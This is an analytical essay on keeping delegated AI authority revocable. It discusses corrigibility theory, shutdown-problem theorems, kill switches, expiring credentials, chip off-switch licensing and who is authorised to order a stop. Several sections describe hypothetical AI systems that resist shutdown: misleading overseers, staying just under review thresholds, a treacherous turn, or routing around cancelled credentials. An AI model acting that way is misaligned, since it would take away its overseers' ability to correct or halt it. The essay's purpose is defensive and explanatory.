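# Keeping AI Authority Revocable Through External Control

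## What revocable authority means and why cooperation is not assumed

AI authority is power to decide or act that people or institutions have delegated to an AI system. For example, a bank delegates authority when it lets software refuse loans. The authority is revocable if those who delegated it can take it back in practice, soon enough to matter and without losses they can't bear. One way to keep authority revocable is to build systems disposed to accept correction, modification and shutdown, which researchers call corrigibility. The other is external control, meaning any means of limiting or stopping a system that should work whatever the system's disposition, such as court orders, restrictions on chips, power switches and spare systems. People disagree about whether external control is enough without corrigibility, and part of the disagreement is about what revocation requires.

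Authority is more than influence. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) uses the case to separate advice from authority, and notes that the separation lasts only while judges can still form their own view. A judge who distrusts the score can ignore it, but that option disappears once software acts. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes a shift from language models that produce text on request to AI agents that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. An agent books the flight that a language model would only have suggested, so someone has to step in if the booking is a mistake.

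Suppose a national benefits agency lets an AI system decide claims and issue payments. The system checks each application against tax and employment records, sets the amount and instructs the bank to pay. No caseworker approves its decisions. If one did, the system would formally be an adviser, although a caseworker with ninety seconds per file would probably approve nearly everything, leaving the system to decide in practice. A statute does, however, let the minister withdraw the system's authority at any time.

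That right may be less useful than it seems. Suppose the agency has let its caseworkers go, the old software no longer runs, and payments are due on Thursday. The minister still has the legal right, but she can't use it. Conversely, a technician at the data centre could cut the power tonight without having any right to do so.

### What revocation requires

The minister can take back the system's authority only if four conditions hold. Somebody must have the right to revoke it, and that person must learn in time that they should. The means of stopping the system must work whatever the system does, and the service must continue after the authority is withdrawn.

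Suppose the system starts rejecting valid claims from seasonal workers. The head of the agency thinks only the minister can suspend it, the minister's lawyers think the contract leaves that decision to the supplier, and the supplier is waiting for a written order. All of them know about the fault, and the supplier has a working switch on its console, but the system keeps rejecting claims while they write to each other.

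Now suppose the agency head has clear authority but learns of problems only from quarterly figures that the system itself compiles. An error that begins in January continues until she stops it in April, and by then some claimants have lost their homes. Delegation has long had this difficulty. Kolt points out that the cost of monitoring an agent typically rises with the complexity of the work and the agent's discretion. Speed makes the problem worse. Kolt quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1960 described machines so fast that "we have not the data to intervene before the action is complete".

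Stopping the system can fail even when the right person gives the order promptly. A stop command that the system has to read and carry out works only if the system handles it as intended, which is what is in doubt. Cancelling the system's credentials at the bank is better, but it still fails if the system holds a second set or has already submitted next month's payments.

A shutdown can also succeed and then be reversed. Suppose an AI system that handles payments to households goes down at noon, and nobody gets paid. By evening, several million households have no rent money, and the minister orders the system back on with the fault unrepaired. Officials who foresee this will also want much stronger evidence before they stop anything, so a service that can't run without the system weakens the other safeguards even before anyone tries to shut it down.

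Formal work on shutdown has arrived at something close to this list. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, model a person who may ask an AI system to shut down, and they define three conditions:

- Obedience: if the person asks for shutdown, the system shuts down with probability 1.
- Vigilance: the person asks whenever, on the information she has, stopping has a higher expected value than letting the system run.
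- Caution: the expected value of shutting down is never below a neutral level, which the model sets at zero.

They prove that a system meeting all three leaves the person no worse off than neutral in expectation. Caution is needed because a system could otherwise obey every order, keep its overseer fully informed, and still escape shutdown by making itself indispensable. A well-informed overseer would then have good reason not to ask it to shut down. The minister at noon is in that position. The model has no counterpart to the right to revoke, since it contains only one human and nobody who could dispute her standing.

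Carey and Everitt also treat the system's decision to obey and the shutdown itself as separate events, so their model covers cases where a human shuts the system down regardless of what it decides. A system can therefore meet their definition of obedience without choosing to obey, which leaves room for external control. However, a system could meet all three conditions and still manipulate people about other things, provided it did enough good at the same time. Their example is an agent that cures cancer while persuading its user to give it more computing power.

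### Why political theory asks for revocability

Democracies already delegate power to unelected bodies. According to theorists of delegation, this is tolerable only if the party that delegates (the principal) can monitor the party that acts (the agent), assess its performance and revoke its mandate. In Rost's example of central banks, legislators with staff economists can compare inflation with the target, question the bank's leaders about a miss and eventually replace them. Rost argues that such checks fail together once an AI system is far more capable than its overseers. That argument concerns systems much more capable than a claims processor.

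Private law has a similar structure. Under American agency law, as Kolt describes it, the agent is subject to the principal's control, but that control will be incomplete because no agent is "an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands". Any delegation worth making leaves some of the agent's work unchecked, since a principal who checked every step might as well do the job herself. She can accept incomplete control because she has the power to end the arrangement.

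The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom gives a reason to keep authority revocable even when nothing goes wrong. In Rost's summary, Pettit defines freedom as non-domination. An agent with an unchecked capacity to interfere arbitrarily in people's lives dominates them even if it never uses that capacity. On this view, a benefits system could pay every claim correctly for ten years and still dominate claimants if neither they nor their representatives could contest its power. Claimants would need a way to contest that power even if only the agency or the supplier, and not the software, can dominate them.

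In Rost's account, Evan Fox-Decent's fiduciary theory derives the state's authority from a duty, like a trustee's, to act for its people. The people need not have chosen the state as their fiduciary, but it must act in their interest and the arrangement must remain revocable.

Knowing more than other people does not by itself give someone the right to rule them. David Estlund calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy. However accurately the benefits system judges claims, that doesn't settle who has the right to decide them.

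Rost's oldest case is the Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency with full authority for at most six months. Cincinnatus took the post in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost attributes the resignation to his circumstances: his advantage over everyone else was limited, the community expected him to give the office back, and keeping it would have had consequences. His character presumably helped too. AI systems raise the same question of how much to rely on character and how much on circumstances.

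### Corrigibility and its formal difficulties

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the AI literature's term for a system with the right disposition toward correction. A corrigible system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons, or at least reports that they have broken. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems, which must also be corrigible.

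External control does not require the system's cooperation. Soares and colleagues think this is a poor approach, at least for systems smarter than people. They argue that if a toaster design burns the bread, nobody adds a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. Restrictions that look solid to their human creators might not look solid to such a system, so they want designs in which the incentive to resist never arises. This is sound advice for a designer, but it is less useful to a benefits agency that has bought a finished system and can't inspect how the supplier trained it.

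It is hard to design a system that neither resists shutdown nor seeks it. The obvious approach is to reward the system, in whatever it maximises, for shutting down when someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues show that this reward can be too small or too large. Suppose, for illustration, that normal running is worth 100 points to the system, shutting down is worth 20, and officials are as likely as not to press the button. The system's expected score is then 60 if it leaves the button alone. If it can give up 5 points to mislead the officials and cut the chance of a press to one in ten, its expected score rises to 87, so it misleads them. If the shutdown reward is raised to 200, the system gains by getting itself switched off, perhaps by doing damage on purpose. A reward exactly equal to the value of normal running removes both incentives. But Carey and Everitt note in their review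 of these designs that the system may then have no reason to keep the shutdown mechanism in repair or to avoid building subsystems that ignore it.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot whose objective is to satisfy a human's preferences, though it is uncertain what they are. The robot can act at once, bypassing the off switch, or switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow or stop it. Suppose a batch of payments does 10 points of good with probability 0.6 and 10 points of harm otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of 2 points, and switching off has a value of 0. Waiting has an expected value of 6 if the human always judges correctly, because she allows the batch when it is good and stops it when it is harmful. The robot's uncertainty therefore gives it a reason to leave the off switch alone.

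A robot that is certain of its action's value may do better by not deferring to humans. If it is sure a batch is worth 10, and expects officials to block one good batch in ten by mistake, it gets 10 by acting and 9 by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deferring is sometimes wrong, and give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let its passenger switch it off. But officials make mistakes too. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) summarises Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' analysis as showing that a robot with too much uncertainty defers so readily that it stops being useful.

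A deeper limit, according to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), is that the robot must already be trying to serve the human, which nobody knows how to guarantee. Soares and colleagues had raised a related worry that uncertain agents in general may be unsure about the facts without considering that their instructions could be wrong. For example, an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction may study whether opiates or stimulants work better, then resist anyone who tries to switch it off for drugging people.

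Thornley (2024) gives the most general argument in *The shutdown problem*. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing, even when they must give something up to do so. Most of the conditions are standard ones about consistent preference, such as transitivity (an agent that prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C). The condition that matters more is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Under these conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects with the button unpressed will reliably act to keep it unpressed, and one with the opposite preference will press it. An earlier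 abstract of *The Shutdown Problem* adds that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to manipulate the button. This is a problem because, as *The Law of Stop* (2026) observes, patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that people read too much into such theorems. An agent may prefer to keep running and also prefer to stop if asked. A human who urgently wants the system off probably knows of some danger, so an agent that cares about the outcome should treat the request as evidence. An agent that cares about human wishes will also mind having defied one, so the condition about tampering no longer holds. This is a strong objection to the claim Thorstad is targeting, that it is hard to build competent agents that will stop when their actions would lead to existential catastrophe. It is less useful to the benefits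 agency, because a minister may suspend payments over a legal doubt or a change of policy, and a system confident in its own figures could take her request as weak evidence of anything except her opinion.

The proposed remedies have drawbacks. One, which builds on Thornley's work, trains agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, so that they have no motive to stay on. Cullen and colleagues got this to work well in small grid-based games where agents collect coins. Thorstad replies that such an agent picks at random between a short run and a long one no matter how many coins the long one offers, so the loss in performance has no upper limit. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2026) claims the first complete formal solution within the off-switch game. His agent has five separate objectives in strict order of priority, with deference to the human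 first and the task last. He bounds the chance of failure when training gets the objectives slightly wrong. Common training methods blend all norms into one learned score and have no such guarantee. Nayebi also proves that if attackers can modify an agent, no general procedure can decide whether the modified agent will ever violate corrigibility, although checks over a limited time span remain feasible.

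The minister can't infer from the benefits system's competence that it will cooperate, and she usually has no way to prove that it will. This is not a prediction that the system will resist her.

### Grades of non-cooperation

An AI system can fail to cooperate in several ways, which place different demands on an external control. The mildest is indifference, where the benefits system neither helps nor resists its own shutdown. If a software update accidentally disconnects the halt command, the system keeps making payments and doesn't report the fault. A switch outside the system that staff test regularly deals with this.

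Interference can also be a by-product of pursuing a task. Suppose the system is set to clear every claim by Friday and has routines for working around technical faults. When officials cancel one of its credentials, the bank refuses a payment, so the system retries through a backup account, as it would after a network failure. It has no plan concerning the officials. To stop it, they need to put the switch and every important credential outside the system's ordinary access.

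Strategic resistance is different because the system's choices depend on what its overseers know and are likely to do. The system might keep its error rate just under the level that triggers a review, or behave well until correction is no longer possible, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. It may never need to touch the switch, because it can instead influence the information officials receive or make the agency more dependent on it. A control that protects only the switch doesn't prevent these easier methods.

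By-product interference and strategic resistance can look identical from outside. If a log shows that a system retried a blocked payment through another account, either could be the cause. Researchers who run shutdown experiments on current systems disagree over much the same ambiguity.

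## The case for enforcement through access, computing power and hardware

The benefits system can't pay anyone on its own. It runs on a data-centre operator's chips and sends instructions over another company's network, and money moves only when the bank accepts those instructions. Any of these organisations can withdraw its service without the system's agreement. Officials can have the bank refuse a retried payment even if they can't tell whether the retry was a routine workaround or deliberate resistance.

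The best argument for external control is that AI systems depend on things people can withhold. An AI system is software, and to affect anything it needs chips, electricity, a connection and other systems that respond to it. It needs all of these at once, so people can stop it by withholding any one of them, as long as they cut off every source of it.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building superintelligence, argues that AI can be controlled through hardware because the most capable systems need huge amounts of computing power to train and run, and the chips are expensive and very hard to manufacture. Unlike uranium, the essay adds, chips can contain security mechanisms that turn a model off when a licence signal is withheld. Nobody has shown that this would work against a determined system. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*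 (2026), AI companies are already building emergency brakes, but researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

An overseer can cut off an AI system's access, computing power or hardware in two ways. She can send an order to stop, which has to arrive and take effect, or she can grant permission for a short period and decline to renew it. If communication breaks down, a system that needs an order to stop keeps running, while one that needs renewed permission stops. Short-term permission therefore suits a system that might not cooperate. It is also riskier for everyone who relies on the system, because a fault in the office that issues permission would also stop the system.

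### Points of intervention

Refineries and chemical plants have long had emergency shutdown systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. In *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji apply the idea to AI. They place possible switches at several levels, from the physical infrastructure an AI system needs to the software and networks through which it acts. At each level, somebody has technical control of the switch and can carry out an order to use it. That person may be neither the developer nor the owner of the system. Two US politicians want the Department of Homeland Security to be able to give such orders, the German broadcaster DW reported in July 2026.

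For the benefits system, the points of intervention might look like this:

| Point of intervention | Who controls it | What it stops | What else it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| User access | The supplier, which can close the agency's account | New requests from the agency | Other work the agency does through the account |
| Credentials | The agency and the bank | Payments and record checks that rely on them | Valid payments waiting in the same queue |
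| Harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) | The agency or the supplier, whichever runs it | Actions through those tools, though the model can still produce text | Other agents on the same software |
| Network | The agency's network staff or an internet provider | Traffic to and from the blocked addresses | Other services that share the addresses |
| Single chip | The data-centre operator | Computation on that chip | Other customers' jobs on it |
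| Whole data centre | The operator or the electricity company | Everything that runs there | Every other customer, perhaps including a hospital |

The narrower switches do less damage, but officials need to know more before they can use them. They have to know which credential a system is using to cancel it, but only which building it runs in to cut the power. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that the same level can offer both narrow and broad actions, since a network operator can block one address or sever the connections between many. Blocking addresses or restricting access may be enough against a malicious customer of a commercial model. An agent that has left its contained environment without its deployer's knowledge may require several broader switches and more coordination among the people who control them.

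Whoever gives the order has to find out where the incident is coming from, which switch would end it with the least disruption, who controls that switch, and how to check that it worked. The benefits agency can answer most of this in advance by keeping a list of its system's accounts, credentials and machines, with a phone number for each. The list takes little effort to keep, and without it staff may be unable to use even a good switch when an incident happens overnight.

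Some of these controls are in daily use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of governing AI through hardware by readiness, and puts a cloud company's power to suspend a customer in the top category. This power is limited because a customer can move to a provider in a less regulated country or buy its own machines.

Engineers can keep a switch out of the system's reach by building a separate control plane, which TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes as a layer of control outside the model's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore's technology regulator recommends the same separation. It also describes responses short of a full stop. An IBM framework first slows an agent's use of its tools, then isolates sensitive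 resources, and keeps a permanent kill switch for critical cases. Google Cloud recommends grouping an agent's actions into bundles that people can reverse as a unit, which for the benefits agency would mean recalling a faulty batch of payments as well as preventing the next one. The survey also covers research on AI control protocols, which aim to keep a capable system in check even if it tries to undermine its overseers, for instance by having people and weaker but more trusted systems monitor it.

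### Credentials that expire

A credential is the digital proof that lets a bank or a database recognise who is making a request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources on how AI agents obtain and use credentials, and found that some credentials are much easier to withdraw than others.

The crudest kind of credential is a static API key, a secret string that works for anyone who has it. Someone has to cancel it by hand, and organisations do this irregularly. Delegated tokens, such as those that let an app read a person's calendar without her password, are better because they specify which resources the software may use. But a token that lets software send email doesn't specify the recipient or the purpose. Workload identity proves which program is making a request. It is short-lived and easy to replace, but doesn't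 show whom the program is acting for. Surapani and colleagues conclude that a secure system has to combine several kinds of credential.

They favour issuing authority only when the agent needs it. In the benefits agency, the system could start with a credential that proves which program it is but gives it no power to pay anyone. When it proposes to pay a claim, a separate authorisation server would check the claim against the agency's rules and issue a token good for one payment, to one account, within the next five minutes. The bank would then check the token and pay.

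If the minister suspends the system, the server stops issuing tokens. The last of the old tokens expires five minutes later, so nobody has to track them down. If the system makes 200,000 payments a day, evenly spread, at most about 700 could go through after the suspension, and probably far fewer, since the system would already have used most of its tokens.

The location of the check affects how well it works. A check close to the model can consider the system's task, but the system may be able to bypass it. The bank's own check is much harder to avoid, but the bank may see only a valid credential, not the claim behind it. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of checks. They also insist that the model's decision to use a tool can't count as permission to use it.

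An agent may divide a large task among sub-agents, each of which needs some authority of its own. Each sub-agent should receive less authority than the agent that delegates to it. For example, a sub-agent that checks one claimant's tax records should receive a token that only lets it read those records. Some token designs let the agent add restrictions, such as a time limit or a maximum number of uses, before passing the token on. Narrow tokens also limit the harm if text in a claimant's letter misleads the system into acting for someone else.

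Withdrawal has to follow the same path. Suppose the benefits system has started forty sub-agents, and each has obtained its own token from the tax office or the bank. If officials cancel only the main agent's credential, the sub-agents can still use their tokens to read records and submit payments for a task that is no longer approved. The agency can reduce the problem by recording which agent created each sub-agent, cancelling an agent's credentials together with those of all its sub-agents, and never letting a sub-agent's token outlast its parent's. This is harder when the tokens come from different organisations. Surapani and colleagues list withdrawal across such chains as an open problem, including how quickly one organisation learns that another has cancelled a permission. Casper and colleagues leave the safe retirement of agents, including the termination of their sub-agents, to future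 research.

Short expiry times also have drawbacks. A token can expire in the middle of a task, and people who have to renew permissions constantly tend to approve requests without checking them, or to grant broad permissions so that the requests stop. In the benefits agency, the authorisation server renews permissions automatically, which avoids approval fatigue but makes the server's rules very important.

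Credentials control only the services that check them. Revoking the benefits system's credentials stops it from paying people, but stopping it from running requires control of the chips it runs on.

### Computing power as a point of control

Regulating AI through the chips and data centres it needs is known as compute governance. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard case for it. Chips are physical objects, unlike data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to copy and share. Large-scale AI is detectable because it often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that consumes a lot of power. Chips are also excludable, because a seller can refuse to supply them, and quantifiable, because officials can count them and measure the work they do. A few firms dominate chip design, chip manufacture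 and the production of the machines that print the finest circuits.

Sastry and colleagues argued that governments could use these properties to see who is developing powerful AI, influence who gets computing power, and enforce rules. They suggested enforcement measures such as limiting how fast chips can exchange data and requiring several parties to approve a risky training run. They cautioned that some specialised systems could be dangerous even with little computing power, and that badly designed rules could threaten privacy or concentrate power. They recommended excluding small-scale computing from the rules.

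President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers and cloud companies to report large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari notes that the computing power used to train leading models has doubled roughly every six months. At that rate, today's largest training run would be one-sixteenth the size of the largest in two years, so a fixed threshold soon covers models that are far from the frontier.

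Advances in engineering have made some enforcement easier. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, already contains secret keys fused in at manufacture and counters that track its operations, and designers of future controls could build on both. Software can also recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic. It did so with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but the operators weren't trying to hide anything. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who are.

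Other developments make enforcement harder. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. It isn't clear whether this method can keep up with the largest data centres, but it weakens the assumption that serious training always happens in one large building. Chip manufacturing may spread as well. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, which some assessments cited by Ansari place generations behind in key areas and others place close to parity in some designs. Export controls that are too strict could speed up that industry's development.

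Most of these measures concern training, which limits their use for revocation. The supplier finished training the benefits system before the agency bought it, so a rule about future training runs won't stop it. To stop it, officials have to reach the chips it runs on, and running a model can take far fewer chips than training it did. If those chips are in a cooperative company's data centre, a telephone call may be enough. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists further controls for data centres, including limiting the connections between chips and fitting the chips with kill switches, which work wherever the chips are.

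### How a chip off-switch works

The most detailed public design comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. Petrie is mainly concerned with chips that thieves or smugglers have taken to places with little oversight. Such chips may be offline and physically shielded, so nobody can reliably send them a signal to stop. His design therefore works like a dead man's handle on a train, which the driver must keep holding down: the chip computes only while it keeps receiving authorisation. It does so in these steps:

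1. The chip contains thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each performs a simple but essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data. When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero and its part of the chip doesn't work.
2. Each block generates a long random number, which the chip's owner passes to the authoriser.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses a private key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
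4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuitry. A valid licence raises the allowance by a set amount.
5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero the block halts its part of the chip, and the chip can no longer compute correctly.

The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. The public key can verify a licence but can't create one, so the chip contains no secret worth extracting. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

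The private key is much more sensitive. Anyone with a copy could license chips indefinitely, and if every copy disappeared, the chips would stop working for good. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, storing the keys in specialised secure hardware, and using different keys for different batches of chips. The design leaves open who the authoriser should be. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a national regulator or treaty body issues the licences and can refuse to renew them if the risks have grown or the operator hasn't followed safety rules.

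The length of the licence involves a difficult choice. Suppose the benefits system runs on these chips, and a regulator tops them up every hour so that they always have enough allowance for about 24 hours at full speed. At noon on Monday the regulator stops renewing. By noon on Tuesday the chips have stopped. (Petrie's blocks count operations and not hours, so a half-idle chip would last longer, but it would do no more work.)

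Now suppose that nobody wants the system to stop, but a fire destroys the regulator's licensing service at noon on Monday. For most of a day nobody notices any difference. If engineers haven't restored the service by noon on Tuesday, the chips used by the agency and every other lawful user stop. A machine that an operator restarts during the outage stops sooner, because restarting resets its allowance to zero.

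With a 24-hour licence, an unauthorised system can run for up to 24 hours, and lawful users can keep working through an outage of up to the same length. A one-hour licence would let the regulator stop the benefits system within an hour, but an hour-long outage would halt everyone. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or physical delivery of storage devices if the network fails.

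A 24-hour chip licence is a slow way to stop a benefits agency's system. If the agency makes 200,000 payments a day and relies only on that licence, the system could make another 200,000 payments after the order to stop, compared with at most 700 under five-minute credentials. Chip licences make more sense as a backstop when the faster controls have failed or the owner no longer has the chips.

Hardware off-switches also still need research and development, according to Ansari, who cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. By that estimate, work that began now would reach most chips between 2032 and 2034. Versions in firmware, the low-level software that operates a chip, could be ready sooner. Petrie had proposed one earlier, but considers it more vulnerable because a sophisticated attacker would have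 only one mechanism to defeat.

### Tampering, stolen keys, old chips and smaller models

Anyone who has a chip can attack it physically, and Petrie's answer is redundancy. Someone attacking a computer system usually has to succeed only once, but here they would have to disable most of the thousands of blocks without damaging the circuits beside them, then start again on the next chip. The goal is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so it wouldn't matter much if a skilled team unlocked one.

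Ansari is less confident about the details. Forty thousand transistors per block looks barely enough once designers add the protections that bank cards and payment terminals have needed. But Ansari thinks the protection can be useful without being perfect. For companies and well-funded groups outside government, it has to make cheating more expensive than compliance. States could probably defeat it on individual chips, though not on thousands at a reasonable cost. For states, the aim is to make tampering leave evidence that inspectors can find, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's monitoring of nuclear material. A flaw introduced at the factory would be more serious because it could affect a whole production run. Petrie proposes auditing the design and taking apart a sample of the finished chips.

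All these attackers are people. The benefits system would need someone to do the physical work for it, so tampering is a stronger objection to controls on a hostile state's chips than to controls on the chips that run the benefits system.

Stolen keys are a worse problem, because a thief with the private key doesn't need to touch the chips. Petrie would divide the power to sign among several parties. If five countries shared it and any three could issue a licence, a thief would have to compromise three of them. Requiring all five would be safer against theft but much less reliable. If each country is unreachable on one day in a hundred, independently of the others, a five-signature rule fails on about one day in twenty, compared with about one in 100,000 for the three-signature rule. These figures are only illustrative, and a war or a network failure could make several countries unreachable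 at once. Ansari notes that nobody has built a prototype for multi-party approval of training runs, and that what should happen when a signatory doesn't respond is still an open question.

The chips that companies have already bought contain no such switch. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) accepts that any hardware regime would leave out a significant share of the world's computing power during a long transition, but argues that rules need only cover new chips, because the uncovered share will fall as these spread. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had an off-switch, the older chips' share of the total would fall to half after ten months and about 6% after forty, even if none of them wore out.

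This is a good reply if the worry is about future systems that need more computing power than the older chips can supply. It doesn't help much with existing systems, because the older chips could still run everything they run today, however small their share of the total became.

Falling requirements for computing power make this worse. Developers can train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, now reason well after far less computation than their predecessors needed. Sastry and colleagues had listed such progress among the limits of their approach. Supporters of compute governance can reply that the most capable systems at any given time will still need many chips, and that those systems most need control. That seems right, but a much less capable system can still do serious harm if it decides benefit claims for a whole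 country. Lowering the thresholds to catch small models would interfere with a lot of harmless research and business. Ansari concludes that thresholds will need constant adjustment and, eventually, support from tests of what systems can do. Credentials fill part of the gap, because the bank can refuse the benefits system's payments however many chips the system runs on.

The remaining objection is political. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) argued that off-switches would raise costs, make American chips less competitive, and leave users at home and abroad afraid that the US government could unilaterally shut down their computers. It added that American policymakers would be outraged if foreign governments tried the same thing. The extra circuitry is cheap by Petrie's figures, although he concedes that it could complicate chip design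 and that a faulty block could disable a lawful user's chip. The fear of a foreign off-switch is harder to answer. Ansari rates remote disablement as speculative on political grounds alone, and notes that even the International Atomic Energy Agency operates with member states' consent and has no power to switch off their facilities.

The usual reply is to divide the keys among countries, but how they are divided also determines who can stop the chips. If five countries hold keys and all must sign each licence, any one of them can halt every chip by refusing, whereas if three signatures are enough, three countries must refuse. Petrie's circuits would work equally well under either rule, and he leaves the question of who decides outside the scope of his design.

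## The case that revocation depends on who may order a stop

A licensed chip stops working when its licence expires, but someone has to decide not to renew the licence. On one view of revocation, that person matters more than the chip. A working off switch protects nobody if the official with access to it has no authority to use it, doesn't know that she should, depends on the supplier for her job, or learns about payments only after they have gone out.

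Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, distinguish two kinds of control. Technical control means that people can monitor, constrain or stop a system. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that they should. Institutional control can't exist without technical control, but an organisation can easily have the technical means to stop a system and nobody in a position to use them. In their account, organisations give control away one delegation at a time, rather than AI seizing it. The benefits agency might let its system handle simple renewals, then new claims, then appeals. Each step saves money, but nobody is given the authority to switch the system off.

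### Four dimensions of a stop

The legal scholar Oren Perez develops this view most fully in *The Law of Stop*. He argues that the phrase "kill switch" makes stopping sound like a job for engineers, when much of what goes wrong concerns rules and institutions. He analyses any stop along four dimensions:

- Technical affordances: what people can interrupt, at what point, how quickly, and with what harm to others.
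- Interruption authority: who may stop what, under which conditions, and against whose objection.
- Epistemic triggers: what evidence is enough to justify a stop.
- Epistemic standing: whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting one.

The last two are easy to confuse. Suppose forty seasonal workers tell a caseworker in one week that the system has wrongly refused them. That might be plenty of evidence. But if the contract defines a fault as an error rate above 2% in the supplier's monthly report, her knowledge has no standing, and she can do little except help the forty appeal.

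People often lack the legal authority to order an AI system stopped. In Perez's coding of recorded AI incidents, this authority was missing more often than the technical means to stop the system, except in incidents involving physical harms or autonomous systems.

### Escalators, refineries and railways

Perez uses three older technologies to show how stopping gets harder. An escalator is the easiest case because anyone may press the stop button, the danger is visible, and stopping is usually safe. Yet when Steven McCluskey fell at the foot of an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and his shirt caught in the steps, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped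 it within about two minutes. Both times the button was there and anyone was allowed to press it, but two accidents are too few to establish that the campaign worked.

A button that anyone can press is also open to misuse. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider.

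Stopping a refinery or chemical plant abruptly may cause the explosion or toxic release that the operators were trying to prevent, because the process holds heat, pressure and reactive material in balance. The plant has to be shut down in a set order, so American federal law gives the job to "qualified operators". The worker who first notices the problem may have only a right to refuse work that he reasonably believes could kill or seriously injure him. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California gave workers more say by requiring refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge order one.

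Trained staff can still misread the evidence. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms signalled high pressure, and the operators attributed the pressure to a familiar problem with condensate. The cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, whose release killed four workers.

Railways must also coordinate stops, because a stopped train endangers the train behind it. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required the guard of a stopped train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, clipping small explosive charges to the rail as he went. A driver who heard one go off had to stop, and had to treat the absence of any further signal as a sign of danger. The company authorized engine drivers, guards, gatekeepers and others likely to be near an obstruction to place these charges, and required them to carry the charges on duty.

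Passengers on current trains can raise an alarm, but the driver decides where to stop. If they pull it between stations, the driver may carry on to the next platform because people can get off safely there. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and the passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no response and couldn't open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody had told the passengers that staff had received it.

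AI agents can combine all these difficulties. An abrupt stop can cause harm, as it can at a refinery. Stopping the benefits system halfway through a batch might leave some households paid twice and others not at all. The supplier, the agency and the data-centre operator each control part of the system, as different parties do on a railway, but they have no common rule book. Unlike a train, the system may also resist the stop or corrupt the evidence for it. Perez adds that regulators of the older machines had the advantage of dealing with one technology in one industry, whereas AI spreads across all industries.

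### A named person and a tested stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a test of whether an organisation has anybody who can stop its AI. A satisfactory answer includes the name of the person who owns the decision, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that an outsider can measure, and a description of a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. If the organisation has never used or tested a stop, Rosenbacke and colleagues would rather it admit this than describe a process.

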